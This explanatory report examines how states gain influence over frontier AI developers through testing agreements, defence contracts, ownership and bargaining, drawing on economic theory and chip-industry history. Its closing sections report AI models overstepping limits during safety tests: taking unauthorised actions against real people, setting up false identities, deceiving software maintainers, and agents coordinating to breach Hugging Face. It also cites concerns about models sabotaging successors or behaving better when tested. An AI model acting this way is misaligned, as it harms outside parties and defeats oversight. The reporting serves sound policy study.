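# Government access deals and defence partnerships as means of state influence over AI developers

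## Why states seek influence over the companies that build AI

Government access deals and defence partnerships are two ways states try to shape the work of artificial intelligence (AI) companies they do not own. Under an access deal, a company lets a government body examine an AI model, usually before release. Under a defence partnership, it supplies, adapts or deploys models for a military. States use these arrangements because private companies build the most capable models. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. The arrangements raise the more general question of whether a state can influence the makers of a strategic technology it does not own.

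States want to use AI and fear what others might do with it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list terrorism, war between great powers and loss of human control among the dangers, and they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. They have seen no credible account of how light-touch oversight could last. The most extreme involvement they describe is a US national project, in which the government itself races to build the most advanced systems. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, so one would expect them to doubt that light-touch oversight could last. Still, their forecast of more state involvement has held up. Within a year, the Pentagon (the US defence department, which the present administration calls the Department of War)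 was in open dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

### What influence there was to restore

People who want to restore state influence over strategic technology usually have the Cold War in mind. Its two best-known technologies, nuclear weapons and microchips, developed in quite different ways.

The US government developed nuclear technology itself, starting with the Manhattan Project during the Second World War (Grogan, 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*). Private companies entered later, only under strict regulation, and they may not develop nuclear weapons. A state that controls the work from the start does not need to bargain for information about it or for a veto over it.

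Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, a private electronics company, demonstrated the first microchip, or integrated circuit, in 1958. It was a working circuit made entirely of semiconductor material. He had no government funding, though he knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. Private buyers were reluctant to buy the new chips. IBM, then the semiconductor firms' largest private customer, left them out of its 360 series of computers. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), two government purchasing decisions moved the chips into large-scale production. NASA chose them in 1962 for the guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force chose them shortly afterwards for the Minuteman II missile. Figures in *Anteing Up* and in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) show that the US government was the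 whole market for a short time.

| Year | Total US shipments of integrated circuits ($ million) | Government share, per Mowery | Government share, per Slomovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | – | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | – | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 55% | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | – | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | – | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | – | 37% |
| 1969 | 413 | 36% | – |
| 1974 | 1,204 | 20% | – |
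| 1978 | 2,080 | 10% | – |

The two authors disagree about 1965, although they start from the same total, so they must be using different counts of what the government bought. The government's share of the market clearly fell, because other buyers bought far more. Its own purchases also grew, to about $208 million in 1978 (a tenth of the market), some fifty times their 1962 level.

While the government dominated the market, it could set conditions that a company would normally resist. The military required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another domestic firm able to make an identical chip, so that no weapon depended on one factory. Mowery explains that companies complied by exchanging designs and enough knowledge of their production methods for a rival to copy the product. They had good reason to accept this, because the orders were large and, in the early years of the industry,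 each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30 per cent.

By the end of the 1970s, civilian chips often outperformed military ones. Slomovic describes the military as having become a small and awkward customer, which wanted chips that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation and that would stay in production for the whole life of a weapon. To catch up, the Pentagon launched the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme around 1980. It planned to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years and ended up spending nearly $900 million over ten. Mowery judges that the programme failed to meet its objectives, and takes the failure as a sign that the federal government had little influence left in a commercial market. Slomovic, who wrote while the programme was still running, was more positive about the engineering because the contractors had delivered working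 chips in the first phase, but she could name only one aircraft, the F-111D, that was receiving them.

The companies' conduct reveals more than the assessment of the chips does. Intel refused to take part from the beginning. IBM took part but combined the new chips with proprietary technology that the Pentagon could not force it to share. About fifteen years earlier, suppliers had given their designs to competitors because the Pentagon asked them to.

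Besides buying semiconductors, the US government used legal pressure to influence the industry. In 1956 the Justice Department settled an antitrust suit against AT&T, the telephone company whose laboratory had invented the transistor. Under the settlement, AT&T licensed its semiconductor patents to any firm at nominal rates. The government achieved this without owning AT&T or buying anything from it. Mowery counts the settlement among the policies that opened the industry to new firms.

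AI resembles chips more than it resembles the atomic bomb, but imperfectly. Grogan notes that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation and public universities paid for much of the early research. The US government therefore had a patron's influence over AI, but it was never the dominant buyer of large language models, which had a mass consumer and business market almost from the start. There is little earlier influence to restore, so a state that wants a say over frontier developers has to build most of it from scratch.

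Grogan would disagree with that conclusion. He argues that governments end up with authority over the security uses of every technology that can alter the balance of state power, whatever its origins. Some of his examples support this claim only weakly. The US government classified encryption as a munition and demanded access to the keys, but by his own account the technology then spread beyond the reach of regulators. Telephone networks are a better example. Private companies built them, and the state later used the law, rather than ownership, to regulate them and require access for national security.

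### Who pays for AI now

The Pentagon cannot simply repeat the Minuteman purchase because of how much the largest US technology companies now spend. In plans given with their third-quarter results, Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in January's plans. The total is about three times what the four companies spent two years ago, and most of it goes to AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

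OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list, but they depend on companies that are. Frontier developers like these rent computing power from the large cloud companies, which also invest in them. Grogan reports that Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI and that Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024.

The largest sums on the government side are budget requests. The Pentagon has asked for $29.5 billion in the 2027 fiscal year for what it calls the AI Arsenal, a plan for secure data centres and AI supercomputers. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) quotes an official who described it as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, which equals the Pentagon's request about every thirteen days.

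A second, larger request is for $54.6 billion for research and development on drones and autonomous warfare, which would be more than 200 times the $225.9 million the responsible group had in 2026. This funding is uncertain because only $1 billion of it is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The Pentagon's request as a whole also relies on money outside the ordinary budget. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that $350 billion of the $1,450 billion requested for 2027 is mandatory funding on top of the ordinary discretionary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the defence spending bill, reports in *Defense, 2027* that it has so far moved nearly $69 billion of that $350 billion into regular funding.

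Even if Congress granted both requests in full, they would total about $84 billion, roughly a ninth of what the four companies plan to spend this year. The comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Some of the private money will pay for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, much of the drone money will buy things other than AI, and the budget years differ.

The first of two more important qualifications is that the US government, which is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year, could outspend any single company on AI if Congress chose to. The second is Grogan's argument that the cost of frontier AI is largely an illusion. He mainly cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he says matched a leading OpenAI model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. If he is right, a state could have a capable model of its own quite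 cheaply. But the cost of one training run leaves out the staff, the failed experiments and the machines needed to serve millions of users. Companies that thought the expense was illusory would also be unlikely to have raised their spending plans by some $80 billion between January and October.

### How a developer makes a model, and where an outsider can step in

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The weights start as random numbers, and the developer makes them valuable in stages.

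The first stage is pre-training. The developer gathers text from websites, books and computer code and runs it through the model on thousands of specialised chips. The software predicts the next fragment of each text, compares the prediction with the real one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Grogan estimates that this takes millions of chip-hours over weeks or months, once for each generation of models. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

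Post-training turns a pre-trained model into a product. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its attempts, and adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Much of the ability that users notice comes from this stage, and its share has grown. According to Grogan, OpenAI used less computing power to pre-train GPT-5 than to pre-train the earlier GPT-4.5. An official who watches only the largest pre-training runs would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

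Developers add safeguards in two places. During post-training, they teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon. Around the finished model, they add filters that screen questions and answers, checks on who the customer is, and contractual usage terms that limit what the customer may do. For a government customer, a developer can switch off an outer filter or rewrite a contract in a day, but removing a refusal trained into the weights takes further training.

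Before a developer releases a model, staff and outside specialists test whether it can do dangerous tasks and try to trick it past its safeguards. Most frontier developers then keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can still change, restrict or withdraw it. Others publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the model. A government that has downloaded a published model no longer depends on the company that made it, which Grogan regards as the strongest position a state can hold short of building its own model.

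After release, developers retrain models, loosen or tighten filters and replace one version with the next, often within months. A government that tested a model in spring may find a different one in use by autumn.

An outsider can intervene at any of these points, with different effects. Before training, a state can control the supply of chips, electricity and building permits. During training, it can demand reports or inspections, though it will struggle to interpret the findings without expert staff. In post-training, a large customer can pay for a version suited to its own work. Between testing and release, the model is finished but not yet public, so a warning can still lead to a repair or a delay. Even this may be late, because the developer's own staff may already be using the model. After release, an outsider can mostly influence who may use the model and for what, and whether the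 developer must withdraw it.

### The public bodies and their instruments

Three public bodies handle most government dealings with frontier developers in the United States and Britain. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. Another is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does similar work for the British government. Both are civilian and work mainly at the testing stage.

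The Pentagon is a customer of AI developers. It wants models that work on its secure networks and suit its tasks, and it often gets them through contractors that build a developer's model into a larger system. Its share of the AI market is small, but that hardly matters for classified work. There, as Grogan points out, the government decides which companies may take part, and excluding a developer also affects the contractors that rely on its models.

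These bodies, and the governments behind them, have six main instruments:

- Under an access agreement, a developer lets a government body examine a model, usually before release.
- Under a defence contract, a military pays a developer to supply, adapt or deploy models, and the two sides agree on usage terms.
- By an order, officials command or forbid something specific, such as the transfer of a model to foreign persons.
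- By a law, a legislature sets duties for every developer within its scope, including those that do no business with the government.
- With an equity stake, the state becomes a shareholder, sometimes through a golden share, a special holding that carries a veto over named company decisions.
- By nationalisation, the state takes ownership and control of a company or its assets.

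## What counts as influence, and what ownership adds to it

A state can use any of these six instruments without changing what a developer does. A company may sign an access agreement because it wanted outside testers anyway, or accept a contract condition it already planned to meet. To tell whether a state had influence, one has to compare what the developer did with what it would have done otherwise.

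In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that one actor has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on an American street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. Nobody would credit him with power over the drivers when they obeyed, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight ahead.

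Dahl also gave the idea a measure, the difference between two probabilities:

M = P(response, if the first actor acts) − P(response, if it does not)

Suppose a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, M is zero. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

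From here on, influence means that a developer does what the state wants when it would not otherwise have done so. This definition is narrower than Dahl's, because his measure does not depend on intent. He allows for negative power, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead. A law that drove a developer abroad would change its conduct, but few governments would want to count that as influence.

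By this test, the chip makers that gave their designs to competitors in the 1960s were under strong influence, since companies do not normally do that. Intel later refused to join the Pentagon's chip programme, which shows that influence over it was close to zero.

Recent cases are harder because nobody can observe what a developer would have done if the state had said nothing. The best evidence is what the company had announced before officials approached it, and what similar companies did without being approached. The order of events also matters. Dahl describes a corporation whose president gets instant obedience for every new policy, until an investigator finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy to him first. Officials can likewise appear to have influenced a company when they announce a safety commitment that it drafted. Influence can also be underestimated, since a developer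 may give way before anyone asks, leaving no request for an investigator to find.

### Access, control and four abilities

This section distinguishes influence from control, although Dahl uses both words interchangeably with "power" for convenience. Officials who can examine or run a model have access. If they find a flaw and the developer repairs it only because they asked, they have influence. If they can order the repair without anyone's agreement, they have control. Ownership is a legal position that usually brings control, for reasons economists have explained in some detail.

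Influence over a frontier developer can concern four different things:

- **Seeing** what the developer has built, including its abilities and weaknesses.
- **Using** the model for the state's own purposes.
- **Directing** how the developer builds it, for instance what it trains the model to do or refuse.
- **Stopping** it, by delaying a release, restricting customers or forcing a withdrawal.

This classification is original to this report. The counterfactual test applies to each ability separately, so a state that sees only what the developer would have shown any large customer has gained access but no influence.

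A state can have one of these abilities without the others. A military may use a model every day and know little about its training, and a regulator may be able to block a release that it had no part in shaping. Dahl gives a good reason not to add the four abilities into one score. He can bring ten students to a Friday afternoon examination they would rather miss, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thinks we can't say who has more power, because no valid scale combines what people do, how many of them do it and how much the odds of their doing it change. Likewise, a state that can see everything but stop nothing can't be ranked overall against one that can stop everything but see nothing.

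### Residual control rights

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because listing every possible event and what each side must do in it costs too much. Someone therefore has to decide whatever a contract leaves open. If a state could write down everything it might ever want from a developer, a contract would serve it as well as ownership.

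"The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. In its example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants another print run. The contract does not mention one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

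On this view, who owns the important assets matters much more than whether the people who work with them are employees. In insurance, Grossman and Hart look at who owns the client list, which an independent agent can keep and an employed agent cannot. The nearest equivalent in AI is possession of the weights and the machines that run them. A ministry that hired a developer's engineers but left the weights with the company would not have acquired the residual rights.

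Ownership adds less than people tend to assume. In Grossman and Hart's model, it gives the owner the right to decide in cases that nobody foresaw. It doesn't make contracts cheaper to write, and it doesn't give the owner more information, because any audit that a parent company can carry out on its subsidiary is also possible by contract with an independent firm. Grossman and Hart concede in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes itself be a residual right, in which case ownership would bring information too.

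Ownership can also harm a business, because managers who expect the owner to interfere put less effort into it. The owner cannot promise to interfere only when it would help, since residual rights are by definition the powers nobody could specify in advance. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only when control raises the productivity of the buyer's managers by more than the loss of control lowers the productivity of the acquired firm's managers.

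*Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* identifies a weak point in the theory, which assumes that owners can perfectly enforce their residual rights. In practice, measuring and enforcing are expensive, and other people capture parts of an asset that the owner cannot monitor. This matters for AI because a government could hold legal title to a model's weights and still depend on a few engineers to tell it what the model can do.

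### When a state should own and when it should contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applied the theory to public services. In its model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison and can put effort into cutting costs and improving quality. Cost-cutting effort *e* saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, and the contract is too vague to forbid the damage. Quality-improving effort *i* brings a net gain of *β(i)*. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit, so he adds effort until the last unit brings him exactly one in return. His return depends on who owns the facility.

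| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor owns | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| State owns | (λ/2) × (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) × β′(i) = 1 |

A contractor who owns the facility keeps all the savings from cutting costs and ignores the damage to quality, so he cuts too much. He needs extra money from the state to make an improvement, and because the two sides split gains equally, he receives half its value and improves too little. A public manager needs permission both to cut costs and to make improvements, so he takes the damage into account, but he gets only half of any gain. He gets less than half if the state can replace him and carry out his idea without him (λ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the gain that depends on his staying). Private ownership therefore always produces lower costs,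 but quality may be higher or lower than under public ownership.

Hart and colleagues explain public managers' weak incentives by assuming that the state can replace its managers more easily. A later paper, *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, instead attributes the weak incentives to the managers' lack of control rights, which goes with softer budgets. On either explanation, a state that takes over an inventive company should expect less invention from it.

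The US immigration service hired a company called ESMOR to run a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey. The contract specified what types of workers ESMOR had to employ, but a gap in those terms let it hire guards whose experience was in guarding warehouse goods. ESMOR also broke the contract's training requirements, and the agency did not do what it could to enforce them. When a riot began in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

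Hart and colleagues think a state should usually buy its weapons from private firms, because innovation in weapons matters enormously and the contract can protect quality by setting precise performance requirements. They think a state should run its own foreign policy, because it cannot describe in advance what it will want. If a private company ran the State Department, the government would have to buy the company's consent each time it changed its mind about another country. They think a state should also run its own armed forces, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency and demand a huge payment. A general in a public army could still be treacherous, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract to dismiss a contractor.

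Frontier AI fits neither verdict well. It resembles weapons in that innovation matters a great deal and private firms have been good at it. But it is closer to foreign policy in how hard it is to specify in a contract. A contract can fix a missile's range, but nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose AI system whose own developer discovers its abilities by testing. The economic model also assumes that the government is the only possible customer, which is plainly false of companies with a mass market. Its basic version further assumes that officials act in the public interest. Without that assumption, corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private owner will pay a larger bribe, and politicians who want jobs for their supporters privatise too little. An analysis of AI would also have to include the danger that a government uses a powerful system against its own citizens,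 which public ownership makes easier.

### A model with an ability nobody foresaw

Suppose an agreement gives a state the right to test, before release, whether a developer's models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under a separate supply contract, its army uses the current model to translate and summarise documents. Six weeks after release, users discover that the model can work out exactly where a photographer stood from an ordinary snapshot, and soldiers often post snapshots. Neither document mentions this ability. The state wants to study it, use it against an enemy's soldiers, and have the developer train it out of the public version and take the model off the market until that is done.

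Under the two contracts, the developer decides nearly everything. The testing right covered only two named dangers before release, so further study, retraining and withdrawal all need the company's consent. Whether the army may use the location-finding ability depends on the usage terms. If they allow only listed uses, the developer decides, because location-finding is not listed. If they list prohibited uses and allow the rest, the army decides. A customer can therefore buy the residual right over *use* without buying any part of the company.

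Regulation changes less than one might expect. Hart and colleagues observe in passing that any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract, and a law that names biological and cyber dangers has the same gap as the testing agreement. Until somebody fills it, the developer may go on selling. Unlike an ordinary customer, however, a state can write the missing clause without the developer's agreement. If the law already lets officials suspend any model that poses a serious risk to security, they can act the same day, though the developer may challenge them in court. Otherwise, the legislature has to amend the law, and the photographs stay online until it does.

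Under full ownership, the state decides all four questions. It can instruct the managers to withdraw the model without a contract clause covering the case or a new law. But lenders may have claims on the company's assets, and the state must still follow its own laws. The instruction would also achieve little if the company had already published the weights.

Part-ownership may not give a state control of a developer. Shareholders hold control as a group and delegate it to a board, so a state with a tenth of the shares would have to persuade the other shareholders. A golden share gives the state only specific rights, and if its vetoes do not cover the withdrawal of a model, the state can only ask the developer not to withdraw it.

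### Bargaining power

A state can get what it wants by asking, even from a developer it does not own. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides renegotiate without cost after an unforeseen event and always reach the efficient outcome. If withdrawing a model is worth $50 million to the state and costs the developer $20 million, the developer withdraws it whoever owns the developer, so ownership in effect determines who pays. With a private owner, the state pays between $20 million and $50 million, or $35 million if the two sides split the gain equally. This result depends on both sides knowing the stakes and having time to negotiate, and they may lack both in a security emergency.

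The price depends on what each side would lose if the deal failed. In an invented example, a state wants a developer to adapt a model for its army. The work is worth $90 million to the state and costs the developer $30 million. If talks fail, the state can buy a poorer model elsewhere, which would leave it $20 million better off, and the developer can put the same staff on commercial work and earn $10 million.

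At a price of 60, the state and the developer would each end up with 30, which is 10 better than the state's fallback and 20 better than the developer's. The developer has more to lose, so it accepts a lower price. Hart and colleagues use the rule that the two sides divide the gain equally, which lowers the price to 55, where each would lose 15 by walking away.

| Situation | State's fallback | Developer's fallback | Agreed price | Each side's loss if talks fail |
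|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have alternatives | 20 | 10 | 55 | 15 |
| The state has no substitute model | 0 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| The state can cost the developer 40 in other business | 20 | −30 | 35 | 35 |
| The same threat would also cost the state 30 | −10 | −30 | 50 | 50 |

Money here represents anything the two sides can trade. If the price is fixed, the same pressure affects usage terms or how much the developer shows government testers. Threatening to shut the developer out of other business is very effective in the third row but gains the state almost nothing in the fourth, where carrying out the threat would disrupt the state's own systems. A state that already relies on a company's model is probably in the fourth row.

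Bargaining power is only what Dahl calls the base of power, the resources an actor could exploit. He describes the base as passive until the actor uses some means to exploit it, such as a promise or a threat. A large defence budget, for example, does not influence a frontier developer until an official attaches a condition to the money.

### The state's dependence on business

The objection is that the pressure may run mainly from businesses to governments. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the general case in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) summarises his argument that a government cannot compel people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, the government would automatically be punished with unemployment and capital flight, without any lobbying, so no serious party proposes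 this. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), an essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, concludes from this that businesses shape the political agenda, usually together and sometimes singly, because they make the final decisions about where capital goes.

AI looks like a strong case for Lindblom's argument. The US government wants to stay ahead of China and benefits from the growth from some $740 billion of planned investment, so it has a lot to lose if companies invest less. This kind of influence is also easy to miss, because a ministry that drops a rule before publishing it leaves no evidence that it gave in.

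Yet businesses often lose political fights. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper 2015) notes that scholars who stressed the state's dependence on capital struggled to explain these defeats. In Latin America, business groups have varied widely in their success at blocking tax increases (Duck of Minerva, *Structural Power in Latin America*). Businesses lose partly because they depend on states too. Their future income requires access to markets, which states regulate (Duck of Minerva, *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*). For this reason, *Structural power and the study of business* (Culpepper 2015) treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies. Lindblom's argument is also stronger for an industry than for one company, because if a single developer holds back, its rivals can take the business and the state loses little.

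Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, apply the idea of two-way power to AI. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other's actions and autonomy, and they sort the possibilities into four:

| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **State acts on companies** | US deregulation and support for data centres under President Trump | EU digital laws, with fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover |
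| **Company acts on states** | DeepSeek's censored models and their use in Chinese government services | Meta's platforms, which Russia used to interfere in the 2016 US election |

Their main point is that one side can gain without the other losing. This is also true of the invented army contract, which leaves both sides above their fallback. Their categories do not measure influence in the sense used here, however. The US government strengthened companies by removing rules they disliked, but this did not get them to do anything against their inclination. The authors acknowledge that they have no quantitative measures and often cannot tell whether a company weakens a state on purpose. The Meta case shows this difficulty, because Russia ran the campaign and Meta supplied the platform.

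They also concede that their framework leaves out later reactions, such as when a state gains from a company's surveillance technology and then comes to depend on it to govern. The bargaining example shows how an army could become dependent in the same way. In the first year, the state could have bought the poorer model and been 20 better off. Some years later, its staff know only one developer's system and its other software relies on it, so switching would bring no benefit. Because its fallback is now worth zero, the state pays 65 at the next renewal instead of 55, although the developer has made no threat and the model is no better.

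## Access agreements: government testing before release

American developers sign their access agreements with CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The most useful official description of these agreements is NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

### What the developer hands over

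The developer gives CAISI's testers a model before its release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. This helps them measure what the model can do, because when a model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, testers can't tell whether it could give detailed information about it. To test the safeguards, they need the version with its usual safeguards in place.

Experts from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Judging whether a model's answer about weapons is right may require classified information, which a government can supply but most private testers cannot.

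NIST did not specify in what form the companies supply their models, but a private tester's experience gives some idea. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let it use the final version and a version without safeguards over an internet connection, so the weights stayed with the company. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received written answers to a questionnaire about risks. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Government testers may well get more access, particularly for classified work.

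CAISI shares its findings with the developer, and officials use them to track what the most advanced models can do. NIST gives "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the agreements, so if the results are bad, the developer can choose to retrain the model, add a filter, postpone the release or carry on as planned.

### From the 2024 agreements to the 30-day review

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI, which the Biden administration had set up the year before, was then called the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and spoke of a move away from regulation. However, the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes its main work as largely unchanged. It still tests whether models could help with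 cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

The two companies later renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware counts these five as all the major American developers, though Meta is not among them.

It's hard to say how much state influence the May agreements show. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that they came a day after press reports that the administration was considering compulsory clearance of new models. A company that expects compulsion has a reason to volunteer. But three companies can hardly have negotiated their agreements overnight, and developers were already allowing outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had explained six months earlier that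 the company invited outside experts to check its safety claims. Classified testing is the part of the agreements that the companies seem least likely to have arranged without the state.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review, which was to work as follows:

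1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides on the basis of a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
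3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The review period in the order ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be before the public gets it. Press reports often describe it instead as a review in the 30 days before release. The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. The order does not mention CAISI, although a month earlier NIST had called it the industry's main contact for testing. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, and the Commerce Department has a consulting role.

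Companies appear to have had more influence on the order than it has had on them. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final figure is 30, much closer to what those officials wanted. The administration may have had its own reasons for rejecting the draft, such as the race with China. Still, this is an unusually visible case of a government softening a rule before it takes effect, which Lindblom expected to happen mostly unseen.

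### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that officials had finished the framework on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff met the companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would learn the terms. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and the administration does not appear to have published it since.

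Outsiders therefore know about the framework only through leaks. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing, who said nobody had clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the models together.

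Critics dislike the secrecy for nearly opposite reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears that the companies face too much control, and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, the state has more influence than the order formally gives it, because a company that hopes for government contracts may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. No developer is known to have refused, so his claim remains untested. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published.

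### What testing has revealed

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre- and post-release evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total shows that developers do hand over their models, but outsiders can't tell from it how many tests found serious problems or how often companies changed a model as a result.

The UK AISI has made more of its results public. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off important filters against cyber misuse. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included setting up false identities and deceiving people who maintain software. Nolan, who reported the figures, adds that the institute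 traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

A count of actions without the number of attempts is a poor basis for ranking the two models. Customers would also normally use the models with the filters on. Yet a test that only measured whether they could solve set problems might have missed this conduct. The institute still doesn't fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

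The episode also shows that testing can cause harm. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model broke into another organisation's systems during a safety test. In Meta's case, a contractor had misconfigured the test. A government that asks for models without safeguards takes on the same risk. The UK AISI is now building new network controls and a real-time monitoring system.

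### Models already in use inside the company

Companies were reportedly told to submit their models to the White House review as close to launch as possible. This timing makes sense because testers may learn little about the released product from an early version. But a developer's own staff can use a model for months before launch, which has its own dangers.

The clearest example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan reports that two OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another. The notes grew into an internal message board, where the agents divided up the work.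 The attack came about two months after the first notes, so a 30-day review of a model that was nearly ready for launch would not have covered the period when the trouble began.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that such tests have three general weaknesses. Some of the worst risks arise during internal use, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo is a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers. It sells its expertise as an evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding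 that evaluators need deeper access, but the Hugging Face timeline supports that conclusion.

One leaked detail of the White House framework concerns internal use. During the review, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. A company that stopped using its best model for a month at the state's request would be giving up something valuable, which would be much better evidence of influence than handing over a finished product. But the restriction would last at most 30 days, and staff might have relied on the model long before it began.

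### Who does the testing, and whose models they miss

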